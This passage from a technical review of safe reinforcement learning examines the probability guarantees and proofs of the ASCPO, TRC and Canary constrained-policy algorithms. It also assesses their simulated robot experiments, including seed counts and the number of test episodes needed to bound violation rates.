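The same group had already used this idea for reward. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises a lower probability bound on performance instead of the average.

The confidence follows from Cantelli's inequality (the ASCPO paper calls it Selberg's). Write $V$ for the variance and set $\lambda=kV$. The chance that $M$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[M]+kV$ is then at most

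$$\frac{V}{V+k^2V^2}=\frac{1}{k^2V+1}$$

The confidence level depends on the variance $V$ of a policy that the algorithm has not yet chosen. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace $V$ with $\psi$, the smallest variance of any policy under consideration, and obtain a confidence of at least $1-1/(k^2\psi+1)$.

A confidence of 95 percent requires $k^2\psi=19$, so $k$ is about 44 when $\psi=0.01$. If an engineer fixes $k$ and $\psi$ turns out to be smaller than assumed, the confidence is lower, and it is zero when $\psi=0$.

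#### Why the variance is an awkward choice

With a margin of $k\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality would give a confidence of $1-1/(k^2+1)$ whatever the variance, and no $\psi$ would be needed. A margin of $k\sigma^2$ shrinks faster than the standard deviation as a policy becomes more consistent, so the guarantee is weakest for the most consistent policies.

Suppose the limit is $w=0.1$ and an engineer who wants 95 percent confidence uses $k=44$, believing that $\psi=0.01$. The robot goes 0.085 deep into a hazard zone in half of its episodes and 0.105 deep in the other half. The mean is 0.095 and the variance is 0.0001. The policy satisfies the constraint, since $0.095+44\times0.0001=0.0994$, but it exceeds the limit in half of its episodes, though only by 0.005. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because $\psi$ can be at most 0.0001 if such a policy exists, and $k=44$ then guarantees only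 16 percent confidence.

A larger $k$ restores the confidence but makes the constraint very strict for every other policy. The table gives the values for 95 percent confidence. A margin expressed in standard deviations would be 0.44 for the policy in the last column, regardless of $\psi$.

| Smallest variance $\psi$ | Required $k$ | Margin for a policy with variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
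| 0.0001 | 436 | 4.4 |
| 0.000001 | 4,359 | 44 |

The ASCPO paper assumes that $\psi$ is positive and gives no way to estimate it. If a policy never incurs a cost, its maximum cost is zero in every episode, so the variance of that maximum is zero. If the problem has such a policy, $\psi$ is zero and so is the stated confidence. If it has none but has policies that come arbitrarily close, no positive $\psi$ exists.

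The experiments use a cost limit of zero, which conflicts with the assumption. When costs are non-negative and every variance is positive, $\mathbb{E}[M]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[M]$ is always above zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. The theorem covers only updates that satisfy it, so it does not apply to the trained policies.

#### Variance within and between starting positions

ASCPO has to predict the variance of a new policy from old rollouts. Zhao and colleagues split it into two parts and bound each one separately:

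$$\mathrm{Var}[M]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(M\,|\,s_0)\big]}_{\text{within a starting state}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[M\,|\,s_0]\big)}_{\text{between starting states}}$$

The first part, MeanVariance, measures how much the worst step varies when the robot starts repeatedly from the same place. The second, VarianceMean, measures how much the average worst step varies between starting places.

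The robot's variance of 9,900 is entirely within starting states if it has a 1 percent chance of crashing from every starting position, and entirely between them if it always crashes from one position in 100. ASCPO's constraint uses only the sum of the two parts, so it can't distinguish these policies. It can distinguish both from a policy whose worst step always costs 10, which SCPO's constraint can't do. But the confidence applies to a random starting position, so the robot may still crash every time from a particular one.

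### Checking the ASCPO proof

The proof bounds the variance within starting states by working backwards through the episode. From any state, the variance of the remaining cost equals the variance introduced by the next step plus the average variance from there on. To compare two policies, the proof also has to bound the difference between the states they reach several steps later. It uses the largest value this difference could have, even when the two policies are identical.

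As a result, the bound stays above the true variance even when the policy doesn't change. It adds twice the largest one-step variance in any state, summed over every possible number of remaining steps. Suppose that, at each stage of a 1,000-step episode, some state carries a 1 percent chance of a first contact that costs 1, with little risk afterwards. Each one-step variance is then about 0.01, so the extra term is about 20, even though the variance of $M$ can't exceed 0.25 if $M$ lies between 0 and 1. The current policy may therefore fail ASCPO's test, whereas SCPO can always keep a policy that is already feasible.

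#### The limit as discounting disappears

A more serious error arises in the last step of the proof. Zhao and colleagues derive their variance bounds for discounted costs, but the charges that add up to $M$ have no discounting, so they let $\gamma$ rise to 1. The bounds contain the factor

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^h}{(1-\gamma)^2}=\frac{\gamma\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{h-2})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $h$ is the number of remaining steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the numerator on the right approaches $h-1$ and the denominator approaches zero. For any $h\ge2$, the factor therefore grows without limit. At $h=10$ it is about 856 for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 8,955 for $\gamma=0.999$.

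The October 2024 preprint treats the expression as a polynomial in $\gamma$, which would be finite at $\gamma = 1$. In the bound for the variance between starting states, the term containing this expression becomes $\epsilon H(1-H)$ times the largest KL divergence in any state, where $\epsilon$ is the largest cost advantage of any action and $H$ is the number of steps. Applying L'Hôpital's rule twice to the expression gives the same value, but the second application is invalid because the numerator is no longer zero after the first.

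The printed term is also wrongly negative, so a larger change in the policy lowers the claimed worst case. The term should measure the worst-case prediction error, which grows as a new policy moves away from the old one.

It is possible to repair this step by leaving out the discounting from the start. The proof borrows a lemma by which the prediction error at step $t$ is at most $4\alpha^2t\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state. Adding this up over $H$ steps gives $2\alpha^2\epsilon H(H-1)$, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into

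$$\epsilon\,H(H-1)\,\max_s D_{KL}[s]$$

This is the printed term with the opposite sign. It is finite but very large, about $20{,}000\,\epsilon$ with 1,000 steps and a largest divergence of 0.02. The bound on the variance then squares it. For costs between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25 anyway, and the repaired theorem would almost never give a tighter bound.

The bound within starting states also needs correction. It multiplies the average advantage by the largest possible change in advantage, but positive and negative advantages can cancel in that average while the true changes add up. Using absolute values would fix this and make the bound larger.

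The ASCPO paper presents its method as the first policy optimization method to ensure state-wise constraints with high probability without knowledge of the dynamics, but the printed proof does not establish that guarantee. No corrected version seems to have appeared, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper as a 2024 preprint.

### What the ASCPO program computes

The program departs from the theorem in ways that matter more in practice than the faulty limit. Like CPO, it limits the average KL divergence to allow larger steps. The rest of the changes affect the variance bound itself:

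- Where the theorem takes a maximum over states, the program takes an average in several places, which Zhao and colleagues found more stable.
- The norm of the starting distribution, which equals exactly 1 in the theorem, becomes a positive number that the engineer tunes.
- The largest possible change in advantage, which contains one of the faulty terms, also becomes a tuned number, because estimates of it were too erratic.
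- The printed formula for the current constraint value adds the current variance once, where the constraint in the theorem multiplies it by $k$.

An average over states is not a worst-case bound, and a tuned constant may be smaller than the quantity it replaces, so $k$ no longer determines a confidence level. The program still penalises policies whose worst step varies a lot, which is a reasonable way to discourage rare disasters, but an engineer has to measure how often the resulting policy violates its limit.

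ASCPO also changes how the cost network learns. In any one episode, the remaining charges can only fall or stay level, so the training loss includes a penalty whenever a prediction rises from one step to the next:

$$\sum_i\max(0,\;y_{i+1}-y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the prediction at step $i$. But the network should predict the *expected* remaining charge, and that can rise. A robot in open space may have a 1 percent chance of hitting a pillar. If it slips and slides towards the pillar, the chance may jump to 50 percent, and a good prediction should jump with it. The penalty discourages exactly this warning, although it may still help overall by smoothing out noise.

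A second version, PASCPO, replaces the trust-region problem with a Lagrangian objective that includes the constraint. It requires less computation, but it no longer uses the update that the theorem depends on.

### TRC and the worst fraction of episodes

TRC limits the conditional value at risk of the discounted total cost $G$, so that the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes stays within a limit:

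$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G)\le\frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

An algorithm could estimate this average directly from the worst episodes in each batch, but Kim and Oh consider that too expensive. They assume instead that $G$ has a Gaussian distribution, for which CVaR has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G)=\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\beta}\,\sigma$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian distribution and $\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$ is the point with probability $\beta$ below it. For the worst 12.5 percent, the setting used in the experiments, the constraint limits the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations.

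To find the variance, TRC trains an extra network to predict the expected square of the total discounted cost $G$. If the robot incurs a cost $C$ now and a discounted total $G'$ from the next state on, then $G^2=C^2+2\gamma CG'+\gamma^2G'^2$. The network can therefore learn from one step at a time, as an ordinary value network does. Its targets use the existing cost network's prediction for $G'$.

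#### When the Gaussian assumption fails

A Gaussian distribution is symmetric and can go below zero, whereas the total cost of a mostly safe robot is often zero and occasionally large. Whether the Gaussian formula overestimates or underestimates CVaR depends on $\beta$. For the rare disaster, the true CVaR of the worst 12.5 percent is 80, because the disasters are averaged with many harmless episodes, and the formula gives 174. For the worst 1 percent, the true value is 1,000 and the formula gives 275. The formula is therefore conservative at TRC's own setting in this example, but an engineer who lowers $\beta$ to guard against rarer events would underestimate the risk.

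Tangri and Calliess found a large error of this kind in measured data. They compared the violation rates of their trained policies with the rates a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would predict. The Gaussian estimate was about two million times too low in a task with a four-legged robot on a limited battery, and about 30,000 times too low in a navigation task. These violations lie five or six standard deviations from the mean, much further into the tail than TRC's 12.5 percent, so they are weak evidence about the error at that setting.

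#### The prediction and its bound

TRC predicts a new policy's mean total cost from the old policy's states, as CPO does. It predicts the expected squared total cost in the same way and puts both predictions into the Gaussian formula. Kim and Oh also bound the error, for the squared total in Theorem 1 and for the CVaR in Theorem 2.

A small example shows that Theorem 1 is false as stated. At every step, a robot chooses between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1. The old policy takes the costly action once in a million steps, and the new one takes it in 1 percent of steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, the expected square of the new policy's total discounted cost is about 1.5, above the theorem's bound of about 1.0. The proof assumes that no action has a higher expected cost than the worst state does under the old policy. This assumption fails in the example, where every state has a low expected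 cost only because the old policy rarely takes the costly action. If the bound uses the highest expected cost of any action instead, it holds in the example but is larger.

The CVaR formula also can't be evaluated in this example, because it requires the square root of the predicted variance, which is negative. The predicted mean is correct at 1, but the predicted squared total is only about 0.5, so the predicted variance is $0.5-1^2=-0.5$. The KL divergence of this change, in the direction that TRC uses, is only about 0.01.

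Even a correct Theorem 2 would not cover the policies that TRC trains. Its error term depends on the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state, and Kim and Oh drop that term from the update because it would make the steps too small. They instead limit the average divergence over visited states, which leaves the largest difference unrestricted. CPO replaces its penalty in a similar way but proves a bound on how far the resulting update can violate the constraint. TRC has no such result. The error term also divides by the new policy's standard deviation, so it grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero.

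### Canary and the probability of exceeding a budget

Canary starts from a chance constraint on the total cost of an episode, $P(G>d)\le\beta$. Counting the episodes that exceed the limit would be simple, but such episodes are rare when $\beta$ is small. Tangri and Calliess replace the count with Cantelli's inequality. Setting $\lambda=d-\mu$ and requiring the bound to be at most $\beta$ gives

$$B(\pi)=\Big(\frac1\beta-1\Big)\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\le0,\qquad\mu\le d$$

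The condition on the mean is necessary because squaring removes the sign of $d-\mu$. With $d=10$, $\beta=0.02$ and $\sigma=1$, means of 3 and 17 both satisfy the first inequality.

Together, the two conditions mean that $\mu+\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}\,\sigma\le d$. Unlike ASCPO, Canary measures the margin in standard deviations, so it needs no minimum variance. Unlike TRC, it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A policy that truly meets both conditions exceeds its limit in at most a fraction $\beta$ of episodes. It also satisfies the corresponding CVaR constraint, which is stricter than the chance constraint.

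#### Turning the variance into a running cost

CPO works on sums of per-step costs, and the square of a total is not such a sum. Canary therefore records how much the square rises at each step, as SCPO does for the maximum. If the discounted total so far is $y_t$ and the next step adds $x$, the square rises by $x^2+2xy_t$. With undiscounted costs of 1 and then 2, the square rises by 1 and then by $4+4=8$, for a total of $3^2=9$.

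The rise depends on earlier costs, so the state must include $y_t$ and the current discount weight. The algorithm can then use old rollouts to predict the mean and mean square of a new policy's cumulative cost. The variance also involves the square of the mean, which no per-step cost can represent, so Canary squares the predicted mean. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to a predicted $B$ of at most zero, a predicted mean of at most $d$, and an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$.

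If no policy in the trust region meets both cost conditions, Canary takes a recovery step. When the mean cost can still meet its limit, the step minimizes $B$ subject to that limit. Otherwise the step reduces only the mean cost, because the Cantelli condition guarantees nothing while the mean is above the limit.

#### What the theorem proves

Theorem 4.1 extends CPO's worst-case analysis to this update. The mean can exceed $d$ by at most CPO's slack. The bound on the excess in $B$ uses the same factor, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, multiplied by a sum of terms. The largest term is often $1/\beta-1$ times the biggest average advantage in the squared cost. For $\beta=0.02$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this term multiplied by the factor contributes about 68,600 times that advantage to the bound.

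If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, $B$ cannot exceed about 122,500, so the bound gives no information once the advantage passes 1.8. That is a small advantage, since the squared total can reach 10,000. The experiments also use undiscounted costs, for which the printed factor is infinite. As with SCPO, a proof for fixed-length episodes could give a finite bound, but the paper doesn't include such a proof.

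A bound on the excess in $B$ does not bound the probability of a violation. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that no type of update guarantees the chance constraint. They prove a weaker result about policies that are certain to fail it. Cantelli's inequality, applied to the lower tail, shows that a policy must violate the chance constraint if its mean exceeds $d$ by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\beta/(1-\beta)}$, which is $\sigma/7$ when $\beta = 0.02$. Ordinary updates, and recovery steps that keep the predicted mean within its limit, avoid this region if the new policy's standard deviation is large enough. This gives little assurance of safety, because a large standard deviation only makes the violation harder to prove from the mean and variance.

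#### How much data each estimate uses

Tangri and Calliess make a better argument for Canary, which is that its estimates are less noisy. In a batch of 200 episodes with $\beta=0.02$, a sampled CVaR depends mainly on the worst four. A count of violations depends on even fewer if the policy violates its limit in less than 2 percent of episodes. The mean and variance that Canary estimates depend on every episode with a cost above zero. Tangri and Calliess prove that the squared relative error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of episodes that contribute to it. Canary's estimates therefore stay stable as $\beta$ falls, provided that most episodes have some cost.

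That condition suits battery use better than collisions. If only one episode in 100 contains a collision and the others have zero cost, Canary too gets information from only about two episodes in the batch.

The proof also assumes that no small group of episodes dominates the squared cost. Suppose every episode has a cost of 1, except for one in 1,000 that has a cost of 1,000. Every episode then counts as informative, but about 82 percent of batches contain no high-cost episode and have a measured variance of zero. The result still holds formally, but its constant is about 1,000, which cancels the benefit. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a given variance, but it does not protect against an algorithm badly underestimating that variance.

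### How the three guarantees compare

Two costs show how conservative each condition is at a violation rate of 2 percent, assuming the algorithm knows the mean and variance exactly. The first cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second is the rare disaster. The last two rows of the table give the smallest limit at which a policy with each cost would satisfy each method's condition. The ASCPO values use $\psi=0.01$, which makes $k=70$.

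| | ASCPO | TRC | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that it limits | Largest single-step cost | Discounted episode total | Episode total |
| Intended constraint | Exceeds $w$ with low probability | Mean of the worst fraction $\beta$ stays within the limit | Exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\beta$ |
| Margin above the mean | $k\sigma^2$ | Gaussian multiple of $\sigma$ | Cantelli multiple of $\sigma$ |
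| Assumption about the cost | Variance never below $\psi$ | Gaussian distribution | Finite mean and variance |
| Result for each update | High-probability claim with a faulty proof | None for the update in use | Bound on the excess in $B$, not on the probability |
| Smallest limit, cost of 0 or 2 | 71 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Smallest limit, rare disaster | 693,000 | 251 | 707 |

The first policy never costs more than 2, so all three methods are stricter than necessary, ASCPO's theoretical constraint by far the most. For the policy with rare disasters, the true average cost of the worst 2 percent of episodes is 500. TRC would approve this policy at a limit of 251, even though it violates TRC's own CVaR constraint there. Canary's value of 707 is safe because it exceeds 500, although the policy meets a 2 percent chance constraint at any limit, since disasters happen in only 1 percent of episodes.

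Canary's conservative bound can also rule out policies that earn more reward and meet the chance constraint. In two of its three test tasks, every training run ended with $B$ above zero, so Cantelli's inequality did not guarantee violation rates below 2 percent. The policies mostly stayed below that rate anyway, because the actual costs were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows for.

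TRC and Canary limit the total cost of an episode. Like CPO's constraint, they don't distinguish many light touches from one hard collision if the totals are equal. TRC's discounting also gives late collisions little weight. If costs are never negative and aren't discounted, an episode with a total of at most $d$ can't contain a step that costs more than $d$. But a limit low enough to rule out one hard collision may also rule out many harmless contacts.

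An engineer could combine the strengths of these methods by using the cost increments from Zhao and colleagues' SCPO as Canary's per-step cost. The undiscounted sum of those increments is the largest single-step cost, so Canary's condition would limit the probability that any step exceeds $w$, without a Gaussian assumption or a minimum variance. The running total $y_t$ would be the running maximum that SCPO already tracks. The combination would still need a worst-case bound for undiscounted episodes, and its variance estimates would be unreliable when violations are rare.

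## What simulation experiments show about trained policies

The worst-case bounds are too loose to show that a trained policy is safe, so the practical case for CPO and its successors depends on measurements, nearly all of them from simulators. The tests use very different cost limits, which affects what counts as a good result.

### CPO's first tests and Safety Gym

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running round a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and should avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which they tested only in Circle. They trained each method five times with the point mass and ten times with the other robots. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant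 and the humanoid in Circle.

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. The primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected before then. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to the penalty's size. In Ant-Circle, a coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, while policies trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

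These results are good evidence that CPO can hold an average near a positive limit in simple tasks. But a limit of 0.1 in Point-Gather allows the robot to hit a bomb in one episode out of ten, and an algorithm that tracks the limit exactly will hit bombs that often. Most of the curves show the shaped cost, which adds a predicted risk of danger to the actual violations. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO nearly met its limits without shaping and came closer to meeting them with it.

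*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, whose 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes randomly every episode so that a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two unconstrained methods and a Lagrangian version of each, under a cost limit of 25 per episode. The Lagrangian methods generally kept the average cost near the limit. CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment, though it earned more reward. Ray and colleagues attributed the violations to approximation errors in CPO and suspected that their tasks were harder than those in earlier CPO tests.

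### SCPO and CPO with a limit of zero

In a paper first released in 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in 14 suites built on Safety Gym. In each suite, a robot has to reach a goal among a set number of obstacles of one type. The robots are a point mass, a three-link swimmer, a drone, an ant and a two-legged walker. The cost is the robot's depth inside a hazard, or 1 for each step of contact with a pillar.

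The tests compared nine algorithms, including CPO and TRPO, the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends. Every cost limit was zero, and training lasted 6 million steps, or 30 million for the ant and the walker. Each published figure is an average over two policies, trained separately with different random seeds, at the final epoch (the last round of rollouts).

At a limit of zero, CPO and SCPO both forbid any cost, so they permit the same policies. Any difference here must therefore come from how well each algorithm learns, for instance from SCPO's cost increments or its sub-sampling of zero targets, although Zhao and colleagues attribute SCPO's advantage to its limit on the maximum. The tests can't show which constraint works better at a positive limit, where the two permit different policies.

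The table gives six of the 14 suites. The number after each name is the number of obstacles.

| Suite | Episode cost, CPO | Episode cost, SCPO | Cost rate, CPO | Cost rate, SCPO | Return, CPO | Return, SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Hazard-8 | 0.2944 | 0.1427 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 | 2.64 | 2.58 |
| Ant-Hazard-8 | 0.1330 | 0.0327 | 0.0066 | 0.0021 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| Point-Pillar-8 | 0.5655 | 0.2589 | 0.0166 | 0.0024 | 2.64 | 2.42 |
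| Point-Pillar-4 | 0.5523 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 | 0.0005 | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| Swimmer-Hazard-4 | 0.1368 | 0.1082 | 0.0021 | 0.0012 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| Drone-3DHazard-1 | 0.0706 | 0.0423 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 2.45 | 2.39 |

SCPO had a lower episode cost than CPO in all 14 suites, typically about a third of CPO's. It also had the lowest cost rate of all nine algorithms in every suite.

Episode cost is the average total cost of an episode. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes earlier policies as well as the final one. Neither measures the maximum state-wise cost, which SCPO limits. Episode cost also doesn't show what share of episodes contain a violation. In Point-Pillar-8, the published episode cost of 0.2589 could mean that the robot touches a pillar for one step in about a quarter of its episodes, or that it gets stuck against a pillar for 100 steps in about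 one episode out of 400.

In Point-Hazard-8, SCPO's expected maximum cost stayed at or above about 0.01. Since the hazards had a radius of 0.2, this implies that the robot entered a hazard in at least about 5 percent of its episodes.

#### Where SCPO did worse

One of the baselines, TRPO-SL, adds a safety layer that corrects each action using a learned linear model of the cost. In Drone-3DHazard-1, its episode cost was 0.0044, about a tenth of SCPO's, and it also earned a higher return. In Drone-3DHazard-4, its cost was slightly lower than SCPO's, at 0.0529 compared with 0.0545. The layer failed badly on other robots. In Swimmer-Hazard-1, TRPO-SL's episode cost was 10.0, compared with 0.53 for unconstrained TRPO. Zhao and colleagues explain that the linear model becomes inaccurate when the robot's motion is highly nonlinear.

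The experiments also included a robot arm and a humanoid, with results published only as plots. SCPO's humanoid had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several baselines, because it took cautious detours and its episodes lasted longer. For example, a cost of 0.002 per step adds up to 0.6 over 300 steps, while 0.004 per step adds up to 0.4 over 100 steps. For a robot that has to complete a fixed number of deliveries, episode cost is the better measure.

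#### Return and the choice of baselines

SCPO's return was within 4 percent of CPO's in every suite except Point-Pillar-8, where it was about 9 percent lower. These returns show that SCPO's robots usually reached the goal, but give little information about how long they took. At each step the robot earns the distance it has gained towards the goal, and it earns an extra 1 when it arrives. Without discounting, the rewards for a robot that arrives add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, plus 1, so a robot that takes a long detour earns almost the same return as one that drives straight to the goal.

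Some of the baselines were also weak. TRPO-IPO, which discourages violations with a logarithmic barrier, has exactly the same results as unconstrained TRPO in eight of the 14 suites. The barrier is defined only while the cost is below its limit, and the cost cannot be below a limit of zero, so the barrier probably had no effect.

The Lagrangian baseline's multiplier had a learning rate of 0.005. If the program updated the multiplier once per epoch, an episode cost of 0.5 would raise it by only 0.0025 each time, or by 0.5 over the 200 epochs of training. In Point-Hazard-8 this baseline ended with an episode cost of 0.51, against 0.54 for unconstrained TRPO. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up the penalty, the cost fell considerably but the robot learned the task more slowly. The low learning rate may explain why CPO had a lower cost than the Lagrangian method in nine of the 14 suites, the reverse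 of the Safety Gym result.

### A second round of tests, with ASCPO

In 2024, the same group tested ASCPO in 19 suites from GUARD, a benchmark that also builds on Safety Gym. Zhao and colleagues added moving obstacles called ghosts and compared 12 algorithms. They again set the cost limit to zero, used two seeds and reported final-epoch averages. All the robots trained for 6 million steps.

The tables for the robot arm and humanoid suites can't both be correct, because 33 of the 36 numbers in one match those in the other to four decimal places. A 34th, SCPO's episode cost, is exactly half as large for the humanoid as for the arm. In all 17 other suites, ASCPO had a lower episode cost than CPO. It also had a lower episode cost than SCPO in 16 of them, and ASCPO and SCPO both had a cost of 0.0000 in the remaining one.

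Many of the suites match those in the SCPO paper, so the new tests also give a rough idea of how repeatable its results are. The table compares episode costs from the two rounds of tests.

| Suite | TRPO, first | TRPO, second | CPO, first | CPO, second | SCPO, first | SCPO, second | ASCPO, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
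| Point, 4 pillars | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 0.43 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.013 |

With four pillars, unconstrained TRPO had almost the same cost in both rounds, so the task was probably about as hard as before. SCPO's cost was 39 times higher in the second round. CPO's cost was 86 times SCPO's in the first round, but only 1.2 times in the second. With eight pillars, and for the swimmer with eight hazards, SCPO ended with a higher cost than TRPO, which ignores cost. Software changes could explain part of this, but differences this large could also arise by chance because each figure comes from only two training runs.

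SCPO still had a lower cost than CPO in 14 of the 17 suites. In two of those 14, however, its return was far below the usual 2.4 or so, at 1.26 with a single hazard and 1.46 with a single ghost. The average of 1.26 could come from one run that learned to reach the goal, with a return of 2.4, and another that hardly moved towards it, with a return of about 0.1. A robot that stays away from its goal may also stay away from hazards, so SCPO's low costs in these two suites (0.0021 and 0.0000) are poor evidence of safe navigation. ASCPO's costs in both suites were as low or lower, and its returns were normal.

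#### How close ASCPO came to zero

Zhao and colleagues describe ASCPO as achieving near-zero violations, which fits the results in the easier suites. In the swimmer suite with eight hazards, however, ASCPO's episode cost was 0.7629, only about 2 percent below unconstrained TRPO's, and seven other algorithms had lower costs. With four or eight pillars, a trust-region version of Ma and colleagues' Feasible Actor-Critic had a lower cost than ASCPO.

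The paper also ranks the algorithms by a combined score, which averages each algorithm's improvement over TRPO in return, episode cost and cost rate. ASCPO reduced episode cost by a factor of 70 in the suite with one hazard, but by a factor of only 1.02 for the swimmer with eight hazards. An average over the suites therefore depends mostly on those where the cost was already small, so ASCPO's large lead on this score is weak evidence of how well it handles the difficult tasks. The factor is also undefined when an algorithm's episode cost is exactly zero, as it appears to be for ASCPO in two suites.

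Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about the tail of the cost distribution. They collected 30,000 steps from trained policies for each of three seeds in four suites and plotted the full range of episode costs. ASCPO had the lowest mean and also limited the cost of the worst episodes. This supports the idea that penalising variance makes bad episodes less severe. It does not confirm the intended probability guarantee, because the experiments weighted the variance by $k=7$. With that weight and a smallest variance of 0.01, even a sound proof would give only 33 percent confidence.

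Adding a penalty on rising cost predictions brought ASCPO's costs down faster in four suites, which suggests that the penalty helps more than it hurts in those suites. PASCPO, the Lagrangian version that needs less computation, had lower costs than a tuned PPO-Lagrangian baseline in four tasks but did not perform as well as ASCPO.

### Tests of CVaR and chance constraints

The ASCPO experiments include a version of CPO that limits CVaR instead of the mean. CVaR is the stricter constraint at any positive limit, yet this version had a higher episode cost than ordinary CPO in 14 of the 17 usable suites. With eight hazards, for example, the point mass had a cost of 0.45 under the CVaR version and 0.20 under ordinary CPO. At a limit of zero, CVaR rules out no more policies than the mean does, but it may be noisier to estimate. These results are a poor test of CVaR constraints in general, and they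 don't cover TRC, which estimates CVaR differently.

Kim and Oh tested TRC on simulated navigation tasks with several robots. They report that it met its CVaR limit in every experiment and performed 1.93 times as well as the other safe methods. The limit applied to the worst 12.5 percent of episodes, so a policy can meet it and still have violations much too often for a dangerous machine.

In the most recent tests, from a paper dated September 2026, Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with other methods on three tasks and found that only Canary reliably met the chance constraint in all of them. After training converged, its violation rate was the lowest and fluctuated least. Unlike the tests at a zero limit, these tests measure the same probability that the constraint limits.

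The detailed results for SCPO and ASCPO come from the laboratory that developed both. Other groups have also tested CPO. Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that CPO with a zero cost limit was very safe on a circle task but earned little reward. In the SCPO tests, CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO and still had violations. The tasks and code differ, so one laboratory's ranking may not hold elsewhere.

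### What two training runs can show

Computing time is one reason for using so few seeds. A 6-million-step run took Zhao and colleagues about seven hours, and a 30-million-step run took about 60 hours. With nine algorithms, 14 suites and two seeds, the published tables required around 3,700 hours of computing, or about 150 days on one machine.

Two runs give a very uncertain estimate of an algorithm's average in any one suite. Suppose the two SCPO runs in Point-Hazard-8 ended with costs of 0.10 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.14, close to the published figure, and the standard error is 0.04. With two values, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean. It would run from below zero to about 0.65, with CPO's 0.29 well inside it.

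Agreement between suites is more convincing. If CPO and SCPO were equally good, SCPO would have the lower cost in all 14 suites about once in 16,000 times. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because many suites share a robot, all share code, and the group tuned several settings by hand. Still, the first round is good evidence that SCPO had lower average costs under those conditions. The second round suggests that the size of the advantage is much less certain.

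These results don't measure how often training produces an unsafe policy. If one training run in five fails to learn safe behaviour, there is a $0.8^2$, or 64 percent, chance that two runs both succeed and the problem goes unnoticed. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in ten fails, an engineer would need 29 runs without a failure.

### How many clean episodes a guarantee needs

An engineer with one trained policy can measure its violation rate directly. Suppose the policy has a violation in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and the test episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

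$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The test can include violations, but each violation raises the bound, to about $4.7/n$ after one and $6.3/n$ after two. A 2 percent chance constraint like Canary's is easy to check, since 150 episodes without a violation are enough, or 1,000 episodes with at most ten.

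SCPO achieved one of its best results in Point-Pillar-1, where its episode cost was 0.0040. If an average episode lasted 120 steps, the final epochs of the two runs would contain about 500 episodes, with two steps of contact in total. If those steps were in different episodes, the pooled violation rate could still be as high as 1.3 percent. The pooled rate also combines two policies, one of which may account for every violation.

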